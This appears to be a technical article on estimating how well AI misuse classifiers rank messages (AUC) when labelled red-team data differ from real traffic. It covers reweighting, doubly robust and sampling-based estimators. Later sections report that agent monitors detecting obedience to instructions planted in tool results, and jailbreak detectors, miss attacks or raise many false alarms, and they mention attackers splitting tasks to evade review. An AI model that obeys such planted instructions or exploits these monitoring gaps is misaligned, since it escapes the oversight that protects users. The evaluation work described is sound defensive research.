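In both papers the covariates determine the score, so a label model built on the covariates already accounts for the score. A misuse classifier's score may depend on more than the covariates, and a label model that ignores the score then gives the wrong AUC estimate. In the extreme case where every message has the same covariates, *m* is constant, each pair of messages gets the same weight whichever one is treated as misuse, and the estimate is ½ however good the classifier is. The label model for a misuse classifier should therefore take both *v* and the score as inputs. This requires no new assumption, because if the covariate-shift assumption and the score condition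 both hold for *v*, then by Bayes' rule messages with the same covariates and the same score are equally likely to be misuse in both sets.

A label model keeps a few messages from carrying most of the weight, but it can hide gaps in the labelled set. If the set has no Portuguese messages, an analyst using only weights will discover the gap, because no weights can give Portuguese its share of traffic. A label model will still produce a probability for every Portuguese message by extrapolating from other languages.

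### Why an error in one part cancels

The doubly robust estimator starts from the label model's answer and uses the labelled set to correct it. Let *q*ᵢ be the weights, scaled to sum to 1 over the whole labelled set, and let

*N*(*h*) = [average of *m*ₖ(1 − *m*ₗ)*h*ₖₗ over traffic pairs] + Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ{*y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ⱼ) − *m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ⱼ)}*h*ᵢⱼ.

The estimate is *N*(*h*) ÷ *N*(1), where *N*(1) is *N*(*h*) with every *h* replaced by 1. The traffic average is the numerator of θ̂ₘ. The double sum runs over labelled messages and measures how far the label model's predictions are from the known labels, after weighting to resemble traffic. The overall scale of the weights cancelled in the weighted AUC, but it matters here because weights twice as large as they should be would make the correction four times too large.

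If the label model is right but the weights are wrong, *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ⱼ) still averages *m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ⱼ) among labelled pairs with given covariates. The part in braces therefore averages zero whatever weights multiply it, leaving only the traffic average, which is correct.

Now suppose the weights are right and the label model is wrong. The weighted labelled pairs resemble traffic pairs, so the sum of *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ⱼ)*h*ᵢⱼ matches the traffic average, including the label model's mistakes. The sum and the average have opposite signs and cancel, leaving the weighted sum with the real labels, which is the numerator of the weighted AUC. The same argument applies to the denominator.

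The table shows a hypothetical case in which a classifier scores every security message 0.8 and every other message 0.2. Half the security messages and an eighth of the others are misuse (rates far above those in real traffic, chosen for round numbers). Security messages make up 20% of traffic and 50% of the labelled set, so the correct weights are 0.4 for security messages and 1.6 for the rest. The wrong weights are all equal, and the wrong label model treats every security message as misuse and every other message as benign.

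| Weights | Label model | Weights alone | Label model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The true AUC is 0.69, and the plain AUC from the labelled set is 0.72. When the weights and the label model are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is much further from the true AUC than the plain one is.

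In large samples, the error in *N*(*h*) is the error in each pair's weight multiplied by the error in its predicted label, averaged over pairs. If the weights and the predictions are each off by about 10%, the product of their errors is about 1%. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) gives the matching identity for averages over single cases.

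This matters for flexible models such as random forests, which learn slowly. Their error might only halve when the data grow sixteenfold, while the error of a simple average falls to a quarter. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, show that an estimate built on weights alone or on predictions alone has an error that shrinks just as slowly. In a doubly robust estimate, the errors of the two models are multiplied together, so if each halves, their product falls to a quarter. An analyst can therefore use flexible models for both the weights and the predictions if each model's error shrinks slightly faster than in this example, and if the models are fitted on some messages and applied to others so that noise they memorise doesn't distort the estimate. The paper's proof covers measures such as squared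 error, and the identity for pairs suggests that the result also holds for the AUC.

### What double robustness leaves unprotected

The guarantee covers mistakes in fitting the two models but not failures of the three conditions, because the weighted labels and the label model both take P(*y* = 1 | *v*) from the labelled set. In the earlier example of label enrichment, a label model that fitted the labelled set perfectly would predict that 90% of security messages are misuse, when the share in traffic is about 8%. Perfect weights would carry the same 90% into the weighted AUC, so the two methods would agree on a wrong answer.

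An operator that knows its misuse rate can correct the label model. Steingrimsson and colleagues multiply the odds of a positive label by the same constant for every kind of case, chosen so that the predicted probabilities average to the known rate. In the example, misuse is half of the labelled set and 1% of traffic, so the constant is 1/99. Odds of 9 to 1 for security messages become 1 to 11, a probability of 8%, which is the right value. They derive this method for the true positive rate. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses a related adjustment, exponential tilting, and computes the AUC from the adjusted probabilities and the target's covariates.

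One constant is enough here because the two sets differ only by label shift. If the red team had concentrated on biology and hardly tested fraud, each topic would need its own constant, and one overall misuse rate could not determine them all.

### When the target has labels but no scores

Liu and colleagues developed their estimators for a target population in which researchers know the patients' outcomes but not their test results. They therefore model the score instead of the label. Their model predicts the test result from the covariates and the outcome, and from it they calculate the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. If scores follow a normal distribution around the prediction *M*(*v*, *y*), that chance is

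Φ{[*M*(*v*ᵢ, 1) − *M*(*v*ⱼ, 0)] ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²)},

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances around the prediction in the two groups.

Traffic has the opposite gap, so an operator can use only some of their six estimators.

| Estimator | Needed from the target | Usable on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a sampling model | Covariates of each case | Yes |
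| Calibration weights | Covariate averages | Yes |
| Score model, averaged over the weighted labelled set | Covariate averages | Yes |
| Score model, averaged over the target | Covariates and label of each case | No |
| Two doubly robust estimators | Covariates and label of each case | No |

An operator with labels for a random sample of traffic would have little use for the last two rows, since it already has the scores and could compute the AUC directly. Averaging the score model over the labelled set is possible but adds little, because it replaces scores the analyst already has with predictions of them. This smooths out some noise but adds bias if the score model is wrong. An operator needs Li and colleagues' version to get a doubly robust estimate on traffic.

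Liu and colleagues' simulations are still informative about the weights. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a biased sample of 800 labelled patients and a representative sample of 8,000 from a population in which the true AUC was 0.81. Without any adjustment, the estimate was off by about 0.016 (1.9%) under moderate covariate shift and about 0.023 (2.9%) under severe shift. These biases were 1.1 and 1.7 times the standard error, so intervals meant to contain the true AUC 95% of the time did so 78% of the time under moderate shift and 60% under severe shift. A larger labelled set would make this worse, because the intervals would shrink and the bias would not.

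They then refitted the estimators with deliberately wrong models. Estimates that depended on a single model became biased when that model was wrong. The doubly robust estimator built on sampling-model weights became biased when both of its models were wrong. Calibration weighting stayed accurate throughout, and they conclude it remains valid even when both models are wrong.

The simulation gives only weak support for that conclusion, because the matched averages almost captured the selection. Calibration weighting depends on those averages and never uses the sampling model that was wrong. Selection depended on *x*₁², *x*₂² and the product *x*₁*x*₃. One version of the method matched the average of every covariate, square and product, which includes all three terms. The other left out the products, but in this population *x*₁ and *x*₃ account for seven-eighths of the variation in *x*₁*x*₃.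 The simulation did not test a case like the long coding messages in the earlier example, where the matched averages missed the combination that mattered.

The correction was much larger in their application to real patients. The researchers used patients' power when climbing stairs to predict survival beyond six months in advanced lung cancer. Among 116 US patients from two trials, the AUC was 0.66. Adjusting to a broader population, represented by 7,119 patients from earlier trials, raised all the estimates to about 0.77. Nobody knows the true value for that population, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method adjusted for the same covariates under the same assumptions. The methods disagreed when the researchers compared the two trials with each other. The score models gave almost the same AUC for both trials, while the weighted estimates were higher in the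 second, although the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

### When the classifier supplies its own labels

Using a misuse classifier's own score as the label model makes the AUC estimate circular, even though many classifiers output scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) derives the AUC from the distribution of risk in a population, and argues that it can be read as a measure of how widely the risks are spread. This interpretation holds when the risks are correct. If the classifier's scores are used as the risks, θ̂ₘ measures how spread out the scores are, and no label enters the calculation.

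Suppose a classifier gives half of the messages a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. If the developer treats these scores as probabilities, the estimated AUC is 0.6. If the developer stretches the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.9, but the real AUC stays the same because the ranking of messages hasn't changed. A developer who used this estimate to choose between classifiers would favour the one with more extreme scores.

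Recalibrating the scores against real labels breaks the circle. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe a method of this kind called PAPE, short for probabilistic adaptive performance estimation. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to tell labelled cases from new ones, and convert its output to density-ratio weights.
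2. Using those weights, fit a regression on the labelled set that predicts the label from the classifier's score.
3. Apply the regression to the new cases' scores. For each threshold, add up the predicted probabilities above it to estimate the true positive rate, and their complements to estimate the false positive rate. The area under the resulting curve is the estimated AUC.

The regression doesn't need the covariates as inputs, because the AUC depends only on how scores relate to labels in the target population. The weights adjust that relation for the change in the mix of cases.

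Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They used 959 combinations of dataset and classifier and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 people, and measured errors in units of the AUC's standard error for a batch of that size. The average error was 0.99 for PAPE, 1.06 for ordinary weighting and 1.45 for assuming that the AUC had not changed since the test set. If the AUC were stable, that assumption would still give an average error of about 0.8 by chance. PAPE therefore improves only slightly on ordinary weighting, which already achieves most of the reduction in error.

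PAPE is harder to apply to a misuse classifier than to the census tasks. Its developers acknowledge that it works best with few covariates, and text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Misuse may also be much rarer than the outcomes in the census tasks. If one message in a thousand were misuse, a batch of 2,000 would contain about two. Like the other estimators here, PAPE also fails if P(*y* = 1 | *v*) differs between the two sets.

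### An AI judge as the label model

A language model that reads the whole message and the written policy can predict labels without using the classifier's score. It can detect disguise or intent that topic, language and length don't capture. It will also make mistakes, and their effect on the AUC estimate depends on whether the classifier makes the same ones.

Labelling mistakes that the classifier doesn't share usually make it look worse. Suppose 1% of traffic is misuse, the true AUC is 0.95, and the judge catches all the misuse but wrongly labels 1% of benign messages as misuse. That false positive rate would be excellent in most settings, but misuse is so rare here that about half the messages labelled as misuse would be benign. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's score, the estimated AUC falls to about 0.73.

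If the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes, the estimated AUC can be too high. Suppose half of all misuse is disguised, and the classifier ranks plain attacks above benign messages 99% of the time but disguised ones only 60% of the time. The true AUC is about 0.80. A judge that also misses the disguised attacks would count them as benign. Because truly benign messages far outnumber them, they would barely affect the estimate, which would be close to 0.99. The judge and the classifier are more likely to share mistakes if the developer trained the classifier on the judge's verdicts or built both from the same language model.

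The doubly robust estimator can correct a judge's mistakes if the analyst also runs the judge on the labelled set and compares its verdicts with human labels. (If the human-labelled messages were a random sample of traffic, no weights would be necessary and the method would be a form of prediction-powered inference.) The mistakes cancel if the weights are correct and the judge errs in the same way on labelled messages as on traffic messages of the same kind. The judge may not do so if, for instance, it easily recognises a red team's standard jailbreak templates but not the improvised jailbreaks that real users try. The correction also depends on the labels being more accurate than the judge. If the language-model judge that labelled Reflection AI's traces also served as the label model, every difference between label and prediction would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

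Shi and colleagues study the related case in which the score being evaluated was trained on AI verdicts, and ask how well that score ranks cases by the human label. One of their tests uses Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They had human verdicts on 2,816 early comparisons and trained the score on AI judges' verdicts on 3,590 later ones. The target was 1,499 still later comparisons, whose human verdicts they hid until they had finished the analysis.

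The label model alone put the AUC at 0.797, and the doubly robust correction for a fixed score raised this to 0.825. Measured against the previously withheld human verdicts, the trained score's AUC was about 0.81, so the correction moved the estimate from slightly too low to slightly too high. The full method gave 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. It makes a further adjustment because it estimates the AUC of the score that unlimited AI-labelled data would have produced, which may differ from the AUC of the trained score. The fixed-score estimate is the relevant one for an operator assessing the classifier it is running.

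The correction made far more difference in a second test, in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash predicted whether people in census records earned more than $50,000. With 447 true labels and 552 AI labels, the label model alone gave an AUC estimate of 0.707, and the fixed-score correction raised it to 0.838. The trained score's AUC on the hidden labels was 0.855. Shi and colleagues created the shift in this test by sampling people of different ages, whereas the shift in the Chatbot Arena data arose over time. Neither test involved rare labels or people trying to avoid detection.

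### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for any of these estimates has to allow for error in the fitted models as well as chance variation in the messages. In simulations by Shi and colleagues with 4,000 human-labelled cases, 95% intervals for the label model alone contained the true value only 10% to 30% of the time, because the usual standard errors were calculated as if its predictions were exact. Intervals from their full method contained it 93% to 96% of the time.

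The bootstrap is the simplest way to include this error. The analyst resamples the labelled set and the traffic sample with replacement, keeping each at its original size, then refits the weights and the label model and recomputes the AUC. The spread of the results over several hundred repetitions estimates the standard error. Liu and colleagues used 200 repetitions. Refitting each time is essential because keeping the original weights would leave out their uncertainty.

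The other common method for estimating the standard error uses influence functions. A message's influence value measures how much the estimate would change if that message counted slightly more, including the effect on the fitted models. The squared standard error is roughly the variance of the influence values in the labelled set divided by the size of that set, plus the same quantity for the traffic sample. This method needs only one round of fitting, which helps when the label model is an expensive AI judge. It also separates the uncertainty due to each sample. With millions of traffic messages and a few thousand labelled ones, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

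In their basic form, both methods treat the labelled messages as independent, but red-team messages often aren't. Google DeepMind's jailbreaks, for example, are all variants of a much smaller set of short attacks. If a probe misses one attack, it may miss many of its variants too, so the jailbreaks provide much less information than the same number of independent messages would. An analyst should resample whole families of variants, or sum the influence values within each family before computing the variance. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, even if the weights and the label model are both right.

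## The case for labelling a sample of traffic

All the estimators described so far use the labelled set to learn how likely each kind of message is to be misuse, and they go wrong if that probability is different in traffic. An evaluator can avoid assuming that it is the same by labelling a sample of traffic. If the evaluator picks the messages at random, with probabilities it chooses, it can calculate the weights from those probabilities instead of estimating them with a model. Supporters of this approach accept that labels are expensive, but argue that a modest number from traffic is worth more than a large red-team set whose relation to traffic nobody can check.

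### Weights from the sampling plan

Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the evaluator labels message *i*. A message picked with probability 1/50 stands for 50 messages, so its weight is 1/π*ᵢ*. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) gives the matching formula for the AUC, which weights each pair by both messages' inverse probabilities:

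θ̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ/(πᵢπⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ 1/(πᵢπⱼ),

where *i* runs over the labelled misuse messages and *j* over the labelled benign ones. This is the weighted AUC from before, with 1/π in place of the density ratio. The three conditions are now much easier to meet. The odds depend only on things the evaluator knew before anyone read the message, such as its score and topic. Among messages with the same odds, the labelled ones are therefore a random selection, and their labels and scores are distributed as in the rest. Overlap requires only that every message has some chance of selection, which the evaluator can arrange.

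*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. It treats the patients as a fixed list, each with a true diagnosis whether or not anyone has reviewed the chart, so the only randomness is in which charts are selected for review. Last month's traffic is also a fixed list, and the classifier's AUC on it is a fixed number that can be estimated from a labelled sample.

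The argument doesn't apply to labels that exist for other reasons, such as user reports or an abuse team's leads. An analyst has to estimate the chance that a message received such a label, as the hospital researchers did in the antibiotic study. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes estimating this chance with logistic regression, so the weights again depend on a model.

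A simple random sample is the most straightforward design, but it needs many labels. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of a million messages would contain about 100 misuse messages. Labelling the sample at a minute per message would take one reviewer more than eight years of full-time work. The resulting AUC estimate would be fairly precise. The AUC is the average, over misuse messages, of the share of benign traffic that scores lower. If the AUC is 0.95, the standard deviation of those shares is at most √(0.95 × 0.05), or 0.22, so 100 misuse messages give a standard error of at most 0.022. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator would have about one misuse message and no useful estimate. Even a small sample, however, can serve as a check on a reweighted AUC.

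### Sampling by score

The evaluator can find more misuse per label by labelling a larger share of the messages that look suspicious. If it labels 10% of high-scoring messages and 0.1% of low-scoring ones, each misuse message it finds counts as 10 misuse messages in the high-scoring group and as 1,000 in the low-scoring group.

In an illustrative month of 10 million messages, 1,000 are misuse. The 100,000 highest-scoring messages include 800 of these, and the other 9.9 million include 200. On average, the 800 outscore 99.8% of benign traffic and the 200 outscore 60%, so the true AUC is about 0.92. Labelling at the two rates takes 19,900 labels and finds about 80 misuse messages, while a simple random sample of the same size would find about two.

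Nearly all of the 80 have high scores, but the AUC also depends on the misuse that the classifier missed. The sample contains 0.2 low-scoring misuse messages on average. About 82% of such samples contain none, and the estimated AUC is then about 0.998. Most of the others contain one, which is weighted as 1,000 messages, compared with about 800 for all the high-scoring misuse combined. If that message is typical, the estimate drops to about 0.78. The weights are correct, and the estimate would converge to 0.92 with enough labels, but with a sample of this size it is usually far off. Finding 20 low-scoring misuse messages would take 990,000 labels. Sampling by the classifier's own score therefore saves labels mainly on misuse that the classifier already ranks highly.

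A second signal can help if it catches misuse that the classifier misses. Suppose an AI judge reads the low-scoring messages and flags 180 of the 200 misuse messages among them, along with 0.1% of the benign ones. Labelling everything the judge flags brings the totals to about 30,000 labels and about 260 identified misuse messages. The sample will probably miss the remaining 20, but the estimated AUC would then be about 0.925, close to the true 0.918. If the judge misses the same misuse as the classifier, most of this gain disappears.

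The evaluator can also adjust the sampling odds as labels come in. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant (2020) developed such a method for data in which as few as one item in a million is positive. It starts from a model of how likely each item is to be positive, then revises the sampling odds to make the estimate of the chosen performance measure as precise as possible. For a fixed number of labels, its average squared error was lower than that of earlier methods. Tang and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that uses a pilot sample to decide where to sample next. It reduced the error when the missed cases were concentrated in some risk groups, but helped little when the risk score only weakly predicted where they were.

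### Prevalence measurement at Pinterest

Large platforms already sample rare violations in this way. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy. Each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

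*C* × (*s* + ε),

where *C* is the number of views the item received that day, *s* is a risk score from the site's safety models, and ε is a small positive number. The ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. New items that have no score yet receive a stand-in, such as the day's median. The estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, so a worse risk model generally makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

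A language model labels the sample using a policy description that subject experts have reviewed. Before launching a metric, the team checks the model's labels against majority votes of human reviewers. The system takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. A single sample also provides estimates by country, content age and part of the site.

Dobi and colleagues don't report an AUC, but an operator that labelled a sample of its traffic as they did could compute one. It would look up the misuse classifier's score for each sampled message, then calculate the weighted AUC from the scores and labels.

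### Reviewing only flagged messages

Many labels from traffic come from reviewers who check what the classifier flagged. Using those labels alone causes partial verification bias, the error from treating reviewed cases as representative of the whole population when they aren't.

In the illustrative month, suppose the classifier flags the 100,000 highest-scoring messages, and reviewers read only those and find 800 misuse messages. The true AUC is 0.92. An analyst who counts every unreviewed message as benign will get 0.998 and conclude that the classifier catches all misuse, when it catches 80%. Using only the reviewed messages gives about 0.80, because that figure measures how well the classifier ranks messages within the top 1%. Weighting can't correct either estimate, since the unflagged messages had no chance of review.

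Tang and colleagues propose reviewing every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers check *m* of the *N* unflagged cases, each missed case they find counts as *N*/*m* cases. In simulations, this method was much less biased than analysing the reviewed cases alone, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The team also applied it to an algorithm for detecting breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, reviewing between 125 and 175 unflagged charts for each outcome. Samples that small would be almost useless for misuse, because only one unflagged message in about 50,000 is misuse in the illustrative month.

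### Unlabelled traffic as the benign class

Reviewers can spend their time on misuse because the AUC hardly needs labels for benign messages. Let *r* be the misuse rate, and let *A* be the probability that a random misuse message outscores a random message from the whole of traffic, with ties counting half. The traffic message is benign with probability 1 − *r*, and the misuse message then outscores it with probability AUC. With probability *r* the traffic message is itself misuse. Neither of two random misuse messages is more likely to score higher, so that case contributes ½. Therefore

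*A* = (1 − *r*) · AUC + *r*/2.

The difference between *A* and the AUC is *r* · (AUC − ½), where *r* is the misuse rate. For an AUC of 0.95, the difference is less than 0.00005 at a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.0045 at a rate of 1%. An operator with a rough idea of *r* can solve the equation for the AUC.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift*, use this relation to train classifiers without any labelled negatives. They are interested in fields such as computer security, where malicious examples are public but privacy rules often keep legitimate users' data out of reach. One of their two formulas compares weighted positives from the training data with unlabelled data from the target population. Adapted from training to evaluation, it becomes

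*Â* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*(*s*ᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where *i* runs over the labelled misuse messages, *w*ᵢ is the density-ratio weight, and *F*(*s*) is the share of traffic that scores below *s*, plus half the share that scores exactly *s*. Each labelled attack is placed among the scores of real traffic, and the estimate is its average position.

The estimate no longer uses the benign half of the labelled set, so an excess of harmless security questions there, like the one in the earlier example, does not affect it.

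The problem remains unsolved for the misuse class. Unlabelled traffic shows how common security messages are overall, but the AUC estimate depends on how common they are among misuse. Kumagai and colleagues infer the second from the first by assuming covariate shift, as reweighting does. In the earlier *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the positive class changes but the negative class doesn't. They consider this case common because positives tend to be more varied and to change over time.

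Misuse that an operator has already caught in its own traffic is a biased sample too. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, point out that blocklists tend to contain well-known kinds of attack. They correct for this by giving each labelled positive the weight

P(*y* = 1 | *x*) ÷ P(labelled | *x*),

where *x* stands for everything the model knows about the case. The ratio is the inverse of the chance that a positive of that kind ends up with a label, so rarely caught kinds count for more. The numerator comes from some outside measure of confidence, such as agreement among annotators. For training, the confidence values only have to be in the right order, because the best possible ranking stays the same under any increasing distortion of them. An evaluator has less room for error, since distorted values change the weights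 and therefore the estimated AUC. No weight can represent a kind of misuse that nobody has ever caught, whereas a random sample of traffic has some chance of including it.

### Correcting machine labels with a small sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labelled sample with machine labels for a much larger one. For a simple random sample of traffic, the estimate is

θ̂ = AUC(human labels, sample) + ω · [AUC(machine labels, all traffic) − AUC(machine labels, sample)].

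The first term would be a valid estimate by itself. The bracket adjusts for chance differences between the sample and traffic as a whole. If the sample happens to contain unusually obvious attacks, the machine-labelled AUC will probably be higher in the sample than in all traffic, and the bracket will lower the estimate. Even poor machine labels don't bias the result in large samples, because they are equally poor in the sample and in all traffic, so the bracket averages about zero.

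*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to the AUC. The evaluator chooses ω from the data so that, in large samples, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. If the evaluator samples by score, both AUCs from the sample use the inverse-probability weights, and the result is a form of doubly robust estimator whose weights come from the sampling plan. If traffic is much larger than the human-labelled simple random sample, the best choice of ω reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its value with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between a message's influence on the human-labelled AUC and its influence on the machine-labelled AUC. The variance falls by 81% when ρ is 0.9 and by 25% when ρ is 0.5.

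Their example with real data uses 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines, and measures how well a wine's density separates the two colours. They set aside 2,000 wines to train a model that predicts colour, then treated 20% or 30% of the rest as labelled, depending on each wine's quality rating. The labelled wines alone gave an AUC of 0.790 with a standard error of 0.0153. Adding the predictions gave 0.772 with a standard error of 0.0082. With every label known, the AUC was 0.775 and the standard error 0.0069. Matching the improvement with labels alone would take about three and a half times as many, but the model that predicted colour was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.996. In simulations, machine labels unrelated to the true ones neither helped nor hurt the AUC estimate.

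The misuse classifier's own scores can serve as the machine labels, provided they lie between 0 and 1. Using the scores alone would make the AUC estimate circular, but with this method the human labels determine what the estimate converges to, and the scores only reduce the noise. The evidence so far comes from data with many positives, such as the wine data, where about a quarter of the wines are red. If a random sample of 10,000 messages contains only one misuse message, the large-sample guarantee means little, so an operator would need to combine the method with sampling by score or by an AI judge.

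Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, derive a similar formula using methods from survey sampling. They consider a cohort in which every patient's outcome is known but one test is too expensive to run on everyone. A preliminary model that doesn't use the test has a known AUC in the full cohort. They adjust the weights on pairs of patients until the preliminary model's weighted AUC in the tested subsample matches its full-cohort AUC, then use the adjusted weights to estimate the AUC of the model that includes the test. They show that this is the same as taking the ordinary weighted AUC and adding a multiple of the error in the preliminary model's subsample AUC.

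The adjusted weights can be much more efficient than plain inverse-probability weights, where efficiency is the inverse of the variance. In simulated cohorts of 10,000 with 600 tested patients and an event rate of about 8%, the adjusted weights recovered 85% to 90% of the efficiency of testing everyone, compared with 20% to 55% for plain weights. The improvement was smaller when the event rate was 3%. In a Taiwanese study of 1,998 patients with precancerous mouth lesions, the new design and weights together were up to 1.35 times as efficient as ordinary case-control sampling with plain weights.

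When cases are rare, Zhang and colleagues select all the patients who are cases for closer study. An operator can't do the same with misuse messages, because it has the scores but not the labels. It could use machine labels in place of the known outcomes when adjusting the weights, but this would give an estimator very close to that of Zou and colleagues.

### Privacy, reviewer error and hidden misuse

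Supporters of reweighting reply that labelling a sample requires permission to read the messages. Conversations with an AI system are usually private, and an operator may have promised some customers that no person will read theirs. Those messages cannot be sampled, so the sample describes only the remaining traffic. Applying the result to all traffic requires assuming that misuse looks similar in both parts, which is the sort of assumption that sampling was meant to remove. An AI judge can label messages without a person reading them, but people still need to read some messages to check its labels.

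Reviewers' mistakes distort the AUC in the same way as an AI judge's. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers who wrongly mark 0.1% of benign messages produce ten false misuse labels for every true one. If the mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's score, a true AUC of 0.95 will appear to be about 0.54. Sampling by score doesn't prevent this, because each low-scoring message that a reviewer wrongly marks as misuse counts as 1,000 messages.

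A second review of every apparent misuse message is practical, since there may be only a hundred or so. It will catch careless slips, but not mistakes that reviewers share because the policy is unclear. At Pinterest, experts usually find that the false positives are borderline cases. When prevalence moves unexpectedly, the team relabels the same sample and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues also give a formula that corrects the prevalence for known error rates. Correcting the AUC is harder because it also requires knowing how the classifier scores the wrongly labelled messages.

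Misuse that reviewers can't recognise is a more serious problem, because neither a larger sample nor a second review will reveal it. Tang and colleagues assume that chart review always finds the true diagnosis, but a reviewer who reads a request to break into a server often can't tell whether the owner gave permission. An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking questions across several accounts gives reviewers even less evidence. Reviewers will label such messages benign, and if the classifier also gives them low scores, the estimated AUC will be too high.

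A red-team set has an advantage here, since the person who wrote an attack knows what it was for. An evaluator can therefore test its reviewers by slipping red-team messages into the review queue and counting how many they catch. That catch rate applies only to attacks like the red team's, so using it to correct the AUC on traffic again requires an assumption about how those attacks compare with the misuse in traffic.

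## The case for reporting detection at fixed false-alarm rates

Supporters of reweighting and supporters of sampling disagree about where the labels should come from, but both try to estimate the AUC. Critics of the AUC object that it summarises performance across all thresholds, while an operator runs a classifier at only one. That threshold has to keep the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, very low because nearly all traffic is benign. The critics therefore want evaluators to report the detection rate, or true positive rate, at a stated false-alarm rate.

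### What the AUC averages over

Suppose that benign scores are normal with mean 0 and misuse scores are normal with mean 2, both with unit variance. The difference between a misuse score and a benign one then has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. To hold the false-alarm rate at α, the operator sets the threshold at *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which gives a detection rate of Φ(2 − *t*).

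| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Misuse detected | False alarms per million benign messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 100,000 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 1,000 |

If there are 100 misuse messages for every million benign ones, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 37 of the misuse messages and flags 10,000 benign ones. Few operators could block that many harmless messages. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of queries. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the classifier in this example would catch 10 of the 100 misuse messages.

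The AUC barely reflects performance at false-alarm rates below 1%. The area under that part of the ROC curve is a strip 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. A classifier that caught no misuse at those rates and all of it at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99. Another classifier might score 60% of misuse above every benign message and the other 40% no differently from benign messages. Its AUC would be only 0.80, but it would catch about 60% of misuse at a 1% false-alarm rate.

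Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar gap in monitors for AI agents. One monitor used an agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had just received. The monitor's AUC over individual runs was 0.922. At a threshold chosen on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than the 5% limit required, and a looser one might have detected some of those cases.

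Gao also trained a refusal-predicting monitor to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%, rather than across the whole ROC curve. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. In a version aimed at 5%, detection fell from 72% to 57%, so training for the low end of the curve does not reliably improve detection.

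### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, and a simpler baseline that measures how unusual the text is. They ran each on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published attacks.

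Each threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied to benign prompts from real users. With Llama-2, a detector called MTK flagged 23.6% of the benign prompts in one collection, ToxicChat, and 20.0% of those in another, WildChat. Across the four models, MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Each threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could raise a rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that too.

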